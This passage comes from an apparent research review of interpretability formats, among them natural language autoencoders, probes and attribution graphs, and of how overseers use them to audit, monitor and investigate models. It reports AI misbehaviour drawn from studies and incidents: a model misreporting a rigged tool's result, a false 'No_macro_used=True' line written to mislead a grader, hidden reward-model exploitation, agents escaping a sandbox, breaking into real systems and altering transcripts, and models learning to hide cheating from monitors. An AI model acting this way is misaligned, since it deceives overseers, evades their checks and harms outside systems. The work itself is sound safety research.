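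The failures on shuffled and fantasy facts are weaker evidence, because the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. In a later version of the experiment, a probe trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 0.25. Karvonen and colleagues then tested their activation oracles on a similar set of shuffled facts. The target was given only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to supply the attributes. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without the oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles had never been trained on these facts, so they were getting some privileged information from the activations. They were still wrong most of the time and often answered without expressing doubt.

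### How many of the claims are true

Anthropic announced NLAs under the title "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Claims about a model's thoughts are hard to check, but the descriptions also contain claims about the text the model has just read, which are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract these claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. It rated as true 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a text on Korean history, one description correctly gave the subject as the Joseon dynasty but mentioned a historical source that did not appear in the text. Most of the false claims, like this one, were related to the text.

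NLAs for smaller models are less accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the source text did not support 76 to 93% of the NLAs' claims. This measure is harsh, because a correct statement about what the model expects to come next may count as unsupported. The descriptions were still informative enough for another model that read only the description to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

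One of their examples suggests how a false description can be useful. The text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three different names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These surnames are wrong but resemble the real one, so they may well have helped the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hoped that training would remove false claims. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Yet the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, and in Lek and colleagues' reruns on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. Šekrst and Geld note that false claims related to the text helped more in the deletion test than unrelated ones, which fits their argument that training rewards closeness to the activation,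 not truth.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced each with a false alternative. For example, "Tuesday" might become "Friday". The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true figure is probably higher, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it. The score therefore seems to depend mainly on the general subject, and an individual name or date can be wrong with little effect on the score.

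Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to output a single vector. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of the remaining two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, an average of 2. The same guess also has an average error of 2 without the description, so the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and useful statement.

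Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description together with a copy of the activation blurred by random noise, and trains it to remove the noise. If the blurred copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as (1, 0). With this reward, 61% of claims were unsupported for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 78% under the usual method, and the descriptions were about as useful. For Qwen, the figures were 72% and 84%. The improvement is substantial, but most claims were still unsupported, and the new reward doesn't check whether they are true either.

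### Changing what the describer learns first

Before this training, the verbalizer learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that measured how much these guesses matter by altering them and training new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B.

In the mildest version, every guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to all its descriptions, but reinforcement learning had removed it completely before the 100th of about 780 rounds. In another version, Claude expressed a love of Carthage in every statement, for example through comparisons to its merchants. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage. At the end, two in 1,000 did, and neither was admiring. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and praise of Carthage used up space without helping the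 reconstructor.

This is good evidence that training removes irrelevant opinions, but a bias that varies with the activation might be harder to remove. If the warm start described every kind of hesitation as "suspicion", the word would help the reconstructor recognise hesitation, and the reward would not favour replacing it with a more accurate one.

In the most important version, Claude wrote statements that were related to the text but false. For example, it claimed that a Latin American textile craft described in an advertisement came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers compared the resulting NLA with an ordinary one and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge what share of the claims was plausible, meaning true of the text.

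| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A describer that was almost always wrong did nearly as well at reconstruction as one that was right about ten times as often. One reason may be that even the false guesses usually quoted the text's last word correctly. When the warm start used only the final paragraph of each ordinary guess, which was about the last token, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

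Qwen2.5-7B is small and old by current standards, and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's recipe. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims, although its FVE was only 0.61. A stronger model may therefore confabulate much less, but its reconstruction score would not show this.

### Evidence from changing the words

The best reply to these doubts is that editing a description can change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and used the resulting vector difference to steer Claude's rhyme. But a vector built from text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely even if the model had not been planning a rhyme.

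A second experiment avoids this difficulty. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of one token in the prompt, rebuilt the activations from the edited text, and added the average difference to Claude's activation at that token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word in the answer.

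This shows that the activation carries information about the reward and that the information affects the choice. Šekrst and Geld accept this but note that it doesn't show the state is a belief. A representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to the same edit in the same way. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

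A description can also agree with evidence from other methods. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, as if it had come from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends with 91" active before the tool returned anything. Since the graph comes from a separate method, the verbalizer can't have made up the early calculation.

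Checking whether a claim is repeated takes less work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated a description for each of the last ten tokens in a text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. In practice, they trust such claims more. But the same verbalizer wrote all ten descriptions, so a claim could also recur because of the verbalizer's own habits. The finding also covers only claims about the text.

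### Searching for hidden codes

A verbalizer and its reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that people can't read. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions or translated them into French, reconstruction barely changed, which is evidence against a code in the exact wording. Shuffling the points in each description also did little harm, and none of these changes became more harmful during training.

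These tests would miss a code made of false statements. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a merchant sold apples whenever the merchant in the text was angry. A French translation would still mention apples, so the reconstructor would still recover the anger. Dingeto found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where he knew what each activation could contain. They appeared in all five standard training runs.

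He detected the coded statements by using a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. With the original reconstructor, reconstruction depended on the coded statements in 53 to 89% of cases. With the independent one, this fell to 8 to 23%, while true statements remained useful. Nobody has shown that the NLAs for Claude use such codes. Dingeto attributes the errors in the released Qwen NLA to the activation mostly lacking the specific facts, rather than to codes.

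### Does the model believe it is being tested?

Claims about what a model suspects but doesn't write are the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking part in a test. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, generated descriptions, and counted a response as showing awareness if any description indicated a test. They could not observe what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect that belief.

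First, they compared tests with real use. The descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in writing. They indicated it in only two of 50 real programming sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. This shows that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use.

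Second, the researchers steered Claude by taking the difference between activations for a prompt saying that it was being tested and activations for a matched prompt, then adding this difference to Claude's activations or subtracting it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it made the descriptions indicate awareness of being tested more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. The verbalizer therefore responds to the activation and not only to clues in the original prompt. However, the researchers changed every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the result may partly show that the verbalizer can recognise a vector they inserted.

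Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts for 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. This suggests the measure depends on how artificial a prompt seems, not just on its subject.

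Together, the three results make it unlikely that the verbalizer's descriptions of evaluation awareness are random fabrications. But they don't establish what the state represents because, as Šekrst and Geld argue, a state that tracked only artificial wording or the format of benchmarks would pass the same checks. The percentages also can't be used to estimate how strongly Claude suspects a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than Claude's own written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

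### Controls for a written explanation

People's explanations of their own choices need similar checks. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choices. Outside model organisms, an overseer rarely has such a record of a model's hidden aims, so the explanation has to be tested in other ways.

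| Control | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Give another model the same text and question, without the activation | The explanation may be an inference from the text |
| Use a target model that has learned facts the verbalizer doesn't know | The verbalizer answers from its own knowledge |
| Replace one claim with a false alternative and rebuild the activation | The reconstruction score doesn't support that claim |
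| Rebuild the activation with an independent reconstructor | The claim may be part of a private code |
| Retrain the verbalizer from a different warm start | The claim may come from the warm start |
| Predict the effect of a change from the claim, then make the change | The claim is wrong about what the state does |

A claim doesn't have to pass all of these tests to be worth investigating. The claim that Claude took an English-speaking user for a Russian was supported by the evidence that mattered most, because it led researchers to faulty training data they hadn't known about.

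The last control is the most demanding, because it tests the explanation against the model itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) turns it into a benchmark. Each item is a claim that a particular edit to a prompt will change how often a behaviour occurs. One such claim is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" will affect whether the model misstates the function's range. The researchers make the edit and measure the result. They count the claim as true if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moves by 15 or less. The false claims are also reasonable guesses, so a describer can't reject them just for sounding odd.

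The same approach could test the claim about evaluation awareness more precisely. An overseer could collect real requests that look like benchmark questions, such as a student's message containing a pasted exam question and enough context to show that the student is real. If the state represents a belief about being tested, the descriptions should rarely mention a test. If it represents only the format, they should mention one about as often as on the benchmark.

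## Which forms help an overseer decide

How sure an overseer needs to be about an explanation depends on the decision they will use it for. A false claim about a model's motives does little harm if an auditor spends an hour searching training data because of it, but a lot of harm if a company releases the model because of it. Overseers need different information, at different speeds, to decide whether to release a model, whether to stop it in the middle of a task, what to fix after an incident, and whether to tell other people that it is safe.

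### Auditing a model before release

An auditor looks for serious flaws without knowing what they might be. The work can take days or weeks, so slow tools are acceptable. Missing a flaw exposes users to it, while following a false lead usually only wastes time. An auditor can therefore tolerate explanations that are often wrong, as long as some of them suggest a possibility that nobody had considered.

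Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs can do this. They used a model organism from an earlier experiment, in which Anthropic had four teams of researchers look for a model's hidden aim. The organism is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits faults in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. Its training began with synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

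The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the earlier experiment. The agent could talk to the organism, and in some conditions it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the organism knew its odd habits exploited documented faults in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

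| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable success | Found the root cause |
| All of it | Lower win rate | Higher win rate |
| Only the first stage, which included the invented documents | Did better than with all the data | No further benefit |

In a typical win without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and ran the NLA on the whole reply. Some descriptions, most often those at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, referred to the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

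SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. Their features picked out single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea connecting them. The SAE's training data hadn't included the invented documents. The agents described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had succeeded in 2025 with an SAE trained on those documents and failed with one trained without them.

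The NLA's training data also left out the documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the organism, so its weights already held what the organism had learned from them. The idea may have come from the activations or from the verbalizer's own weights. An auditor who only wants a lead can use it either way. A developer auditing its own model can also start the verbalizer as a copy of that model.

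What the NLA reported depended on which layer it read. This one read a layer just before the middle of the organism, while NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause.

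Searching the first-stage data worked just as well. The agents expected misalignment to come from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched those when they could. When they could search only the first-stage data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. An auditor with the right data and the right search term may not need to look inside the model.

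### Which tools help across many models

A test on one model organism can't show how often a tool works. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

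Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess to it. The milder method trained a model to imitate replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised replies that did.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. It audited each model 16 times with each tool. The most successful tools don't read activations:

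| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model, which writes many varied prompts for the technique and returns all the results.

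Five tools read or changed activations. Their average effect, in percentage points compared with ordinary chat, depended on how the models had been trained:

| | Milder training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour learned from documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Behaviour learned from conversations | about 0 | −3.8 |

The benchmark also offers a rough comparison of formats. Activation oracles, which answer in free text, beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAE features gave little benefit overall, as did the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation into a list of likely next words. One set of models was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent discovered this in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with SAE features and 14 with an oracle. This is some evidence that free text is more useful than labels, although the tools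 also differed in other ways, such as the layer they read (40 for the oracle and 50 for the SAE). Having a helper choose the first words of the reply, which involves no explanation of the activations, worked in 15 of 16 audits.

For some behaviours, none of the activation tools helped. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When it had to write the user's next message, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

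### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without improving the audits. The agent often didn't use the tool it was given. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper. When the agent could choose the first words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

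A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent pursued these confessions. Another tool gave the agent summaries of 50 earlier test conversations. When the agent read these, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those audits, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It missed behaviours that agents with chat alone usually found.

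Even relevant evidence may not lead to the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible problems by writing the expected test answers into its programs. A closely related SAE feature was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. It needed to give the model an impossible problem, and the label didn't suggest that. A sentence such as "the model is looking up the expected answers because it can't solve the problem" would have been much more useful, if a verbalizer could have produced it.

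The researchers say the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and the agent in these tests was a small model. They also caution that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. But the results are a reason to judge an explanation format by whether audits succeed as well as by the accuracy of the explanations.

### Monitoring a model in use

A live monitor has to recognise misbehaviour within seconds, before the model does any damage. It also has to check so many actions that small costs and error rates add up. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in eleven will be real, so a person or another system has to sort through them.

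NLAs are too slow for the first check. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and the transcripts in production audits are often longer. Training also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

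A probe takes far less computation than a verbalizer. It needs 4,096 multiplications to read an activation of 4,096 numbers. A verbalizer with eight billion parameters needs roughly eight billion multiplications to write one token, or four trillion to write 500, about a billion times as many as the probe.

Describing only a sample of tokens saves money but can miss the important ones. If the evidence is in 1% of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 has about a 61% chance of missing it (0.99⁵⁰). On the blackmail evaluation, Claude sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but even the descriptions of tokens next to those remarks showed no sign of this.

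The two formats can work together. A probe could check every action, and a verbalizer could describe ten activations from each of the 1,095 flagged actions, which would take about 5.5 million tokens a day. A second model could then read the descriptions and decide which cases to send to a person. The probe's score would be enough to pause an action, and the descriptions would help someone decide whether to let it continue. But the verbalizer can't recover cases that the probe misses, because it only describes flagged actions.

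Monitors can also read what the model writes, which takes little extra work because the text already exists. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

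Written reasoning may not stay this useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The agents in the July incident also looked for ways to alter or delete their transcripts, because they wrongly believed a scorer would read them. According to Henry, outside investigators found successful small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and couldn't rule out better ones they had missed.

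Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with a monitor asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested: the question invites the model to reread the whole conversation and draw a conclusion it hadn't already reached, and a deceptive model may lie. They suggest that a verbalizer has less opportunity to do either, because it receives only one activation and its training rewards it for describing that activation fully. This advantage is plausible, but they call part of it speculation.

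### Investigating an incident

An investigator already knows what the model did and wants to know why. The work can take weeks, but it has to find the right cause, because developers who fix the wrong one will see the behaviour again. The investigator therefore needs an account of the causes and a way to test it, not just a warning.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was surprising. In the rigged calculator test, the system prompt included an instruction for Claude to report results accurately and a note that the user couldn't see the tool's output. Claude reported the right answer, 491, and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

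When Claude misreported a tool's result, an investigator could suppose that it had misread the output, corrected it, or set out to deceive the user. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had calculated an answer in advance. Some also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy as it wrote the answer and hadn't planned to deceive the user.

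The researchers used an attribution graph to check the claim about the early calculation, and the graph supported it. Both the calculated answer and the tool's answer influenced the reply, but the calculated one had more influence. The graph also contained a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output, which ruled out the idea that Claude had simply failed to process the 492.

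The claim about deception has less support. It depends on when the word appeared in the descriptions, and a verbalizer could mention deception late because the text contained nothing false until then. Researchers could test the claim by telling Claude that the user can see the tool's output. If Claude still reports 491 without comment, concealment is an unlikely motive.

Reading descriptions before building a graph makes sense in other investigations too. Descriptions are a quick source of hypotheses, and a graph is a slower way to check one of them. Starting with the graph in this case would have meant labelling many features without knowing which mattered.

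In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts for repeating code. It used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True`. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, although Claude never wrote this. The false line alone is good evidence that something is wrong. The descriptions also suggest a motive, which investigators could test by removing any sign of a grader from the task and checking whether the line disappears.

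These questions have become more pressing. In a 3 December 2026 update on Anthropic's priorities, Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, people often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision. The team aims for work that will affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

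Investigators don't always have access to a model's internals. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the July break-in. According to Henry, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. No explanation format can help if nobody has kept the model or its activations.

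Henry also acknowledges that the available tools might not have been good enough. He quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents working for a long time in complicated environments. An investigation of this kind could involve millions of tokens, but the NLA case studies involved single conversations.

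### Assuring other people

People who rely on an assurance about a model usually can't inspect the model themselves, and they may have good reasons to distrust the company that built it. They have time to read a report carefully, but if the assurance is wrong, customers and governments may rely on the model where nobody is watching closely.

Scores on safety tests are a common form of assurance, but they can mislead. Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests. It had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it and ran the tests again, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

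The researchers needed a direction, a reasonable idea of what it represented, and a way to change it, not a paragraph describing Claude's state of mind. An outsider can understand the result as a comparison between two numbers. Any change of that size might make a model misbehave, so the comparison is much more convincing if subtracting random directions has no such effect.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says this case influenced how he thinks interpretability should be done. His team now measures its progress on test tasks with checkable results. Under that approach, researchers can use whichever of words, graphs or probes solves the problem, and should try simple methods first.

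For assurance, the most useful formats are those that outsiders can check without trusting the developer. Compact proofs meet this standard, but researchers have produced them only for very small networks. A program that runs an experiment is more practical if outsiders have access to the model. A written description is weaker evidence because the reader has to trust the verbalizer and whoever selected the descriptions to publish.

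Words are still necessary for telling the public what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents that summer in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blames a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Most readers can understand this account, and few could learn as much from a graph. But people can apply the label "motivated reasoning" to a transcript without any evidence about the activations. Anthropic planned to work with METR on an independent review, which gives readers a reason for confidence that the wording alone can't.

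### Better decisions or more trust

An explanation that people find convincing may improve their decisions or only make them more trusting. Measuring how often they are right overall doesn't always distinguish the two. Suppose reviewers have to accept or reject 100 changes that a coding agent has made, of which 80 are safe and 20 are harmful. In this invented example, one group sees only the changes, and another also reads a fluent explanation of each:

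| | Changes only | Changes with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe changes accepted | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Harmful changes accepted | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 78% |

The explanations raise accuracy, but only because they make people accept nearly everything. If accepting a harmful change is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the weighted error total rises from 10 × 10 + 20 = 120 to 18 × 10 + 4 = 184. An experiment on explanations for overseers should therefore report the two kinds of error separately. It should also give some reviewers an equally fluent description of a different activation. If that description raises acceptance just as much, people are responding to the style.

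Most human experiments on explanations of internals ask people to predict when a feature will fire, not to make an oversight decision. Their results are a reason to be wary of relying on plausible explanations. In the user study of semantic regexes, for example, some people misread accurate English labels. People who read the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random direction in BERT found patterns about as often for the random directions as for the neurons.

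Anthropic's blind auditing game came closer to a real decision. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the model's hidden objective, so people can succeed at this kind of investigation with a suitable set of tools. With only four teams and one model, we can't tell how much any single format contributed. And because the model did have a hidden objective, the game didn't measure how often the same tools would lead people to accuse a harmless model, which an overseer also needs to know.

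In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) argues that current methods rarely connect understanding to action, and proposes making explanations more useful to people who aren't AI researchers. A doctor, for instance, would ask about a model's behaviour, receive an explanation in medical terms, and tell the system what to correct. The correction would also test the explanation, because an explanation that identifies the real cause should lead to a change that works. But an explanation adapted to a reader's expertise could also fit the reader's expectations, which would make a false one harder to spot.

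### When the reader is an AI

In both the NLA experiment and AuditBench, the reader was an AI agent. Anthropic has used such agents to help with audits since Claude 4, because human audits take time and are hard to validate. An AI reader removes one of the main arguments for short explanations, because it can read thousands of descriptions or a program with thousands of lines. It can also rerun an audit without remembering the answer, which a human team can't do.

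Words may still be useful to AI readers, since language models learn mostly from text. Activation oracles helped the agents in AuditBench more than SAE features did, even though no person had to read either. The raw output of both tools was too long and noisy for the agents, so the researchers first filtered it in several stages.

AI readers make more formats practical. An agent that reads a causal graph can immediately run the interventions it implies, and an agent that reads a program can test it on thousands of inputs. A format may work well for an AI reader if it suggests the next experiment. The agents with SAE features for programming contests had a true statement about the model but didn't know how to use it.

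An AI reader can also share weaknesses with the model it audits. In the NLA experiment, the organism, the verbalizer, the auditor and the grader were all Claude models. If they shared a blind spot, the auditor might overlook a flaw and the grader might not notice. Calibrating the grader against human judgements on 22 reports reduces this risk in the grading but not in the audit. Using models from different developers would be a better safeguard, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

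### Training a model to have reassuring explanations

Once explanations can reveal misbehaviour, developers may be tempted to train models until the explanations look good. Suppose training rewards a coding agent with its score on a task minus a penalty for how suspicious its explanation looks. With invented figures, the agent could behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Task score | Suspicion | Reward |
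|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and sometimes fails | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cheats, and the explanation reveals it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cheats, and the explanation looks harmless | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The penalty discourages obvious cheating, but hidden cheating still gets more reward than honest work. The agent can therefore learn to hide its cheating without anyone intending it. If training happens to produce a version that represents cheating in a way the verbalizer describes as "writing tests", that version gets more reward, and further training reinforces it. The explanations then become more reassuring while the behaviour stays the same, so the overseer can no longer rely on them to reveal the cheating.

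This can also happen with a probe, a causal graph or any other format. A probe may be especially easy to evade, since the model only has to stop using one direction. Retraining the verbalizer or probe on the changed model might restore some of the lost information, but the developers would have to know that something was missing.

AuditBench provides indirect evidence that training can have this effect. After the stronger training against confessing, tools that read or changed activations did worse than ordinary chat. That training penalised only what the models wrote and didn't target the activation tools. But this doesn't prove that the activations became harder to read, because the tools may have distracted the agent from better approaches.

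Selection can cause a milder form of the problem without any penalty during training. Suppose a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing an audit. If a developer keeps making new versions with the same flaw and auditing them until one passes, the chance that one passes within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Developers can still use explanations to improve a model. When the descriptions of Claude's activations mentioned Russian speakers, researchers used them to find faulty training data. Correcting that data removes a cause of the behaviour, whereas penalising the word "Russian" in the descriptions would mainly have hidden it. A developer should then check the repaired model with a method that wasn't used in the repair, and record how many versions failed before one passed.

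The table matches each decision with the formats that currently have the best support.

| Decision | Useful format | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | Free text for leads, followed by tests of behaviour | An NLA led agents to a hidden aim without training data, but varied prompting did best in AuditBench | The auditor ignores or misreads a good lead |
| Whether to stop a model during a task | A number from a probe, with text for flagged cases | Probes caught reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning missed | False alarms, and misbehaviour that the probe can't detect |
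| What to fix after an incident | Free text to suggest a cause, and a causal graph or intervention to test it | The rigged calculator and the replies in Russian | A plausible but false cause |
| Whether to assure others that a model is safe | An experiment or proof that outsiders can repeat, with a summary in plain words | Removing test awareness raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%, while proofs cover only tiny networks | People trust the summary and nobody repeats the check |
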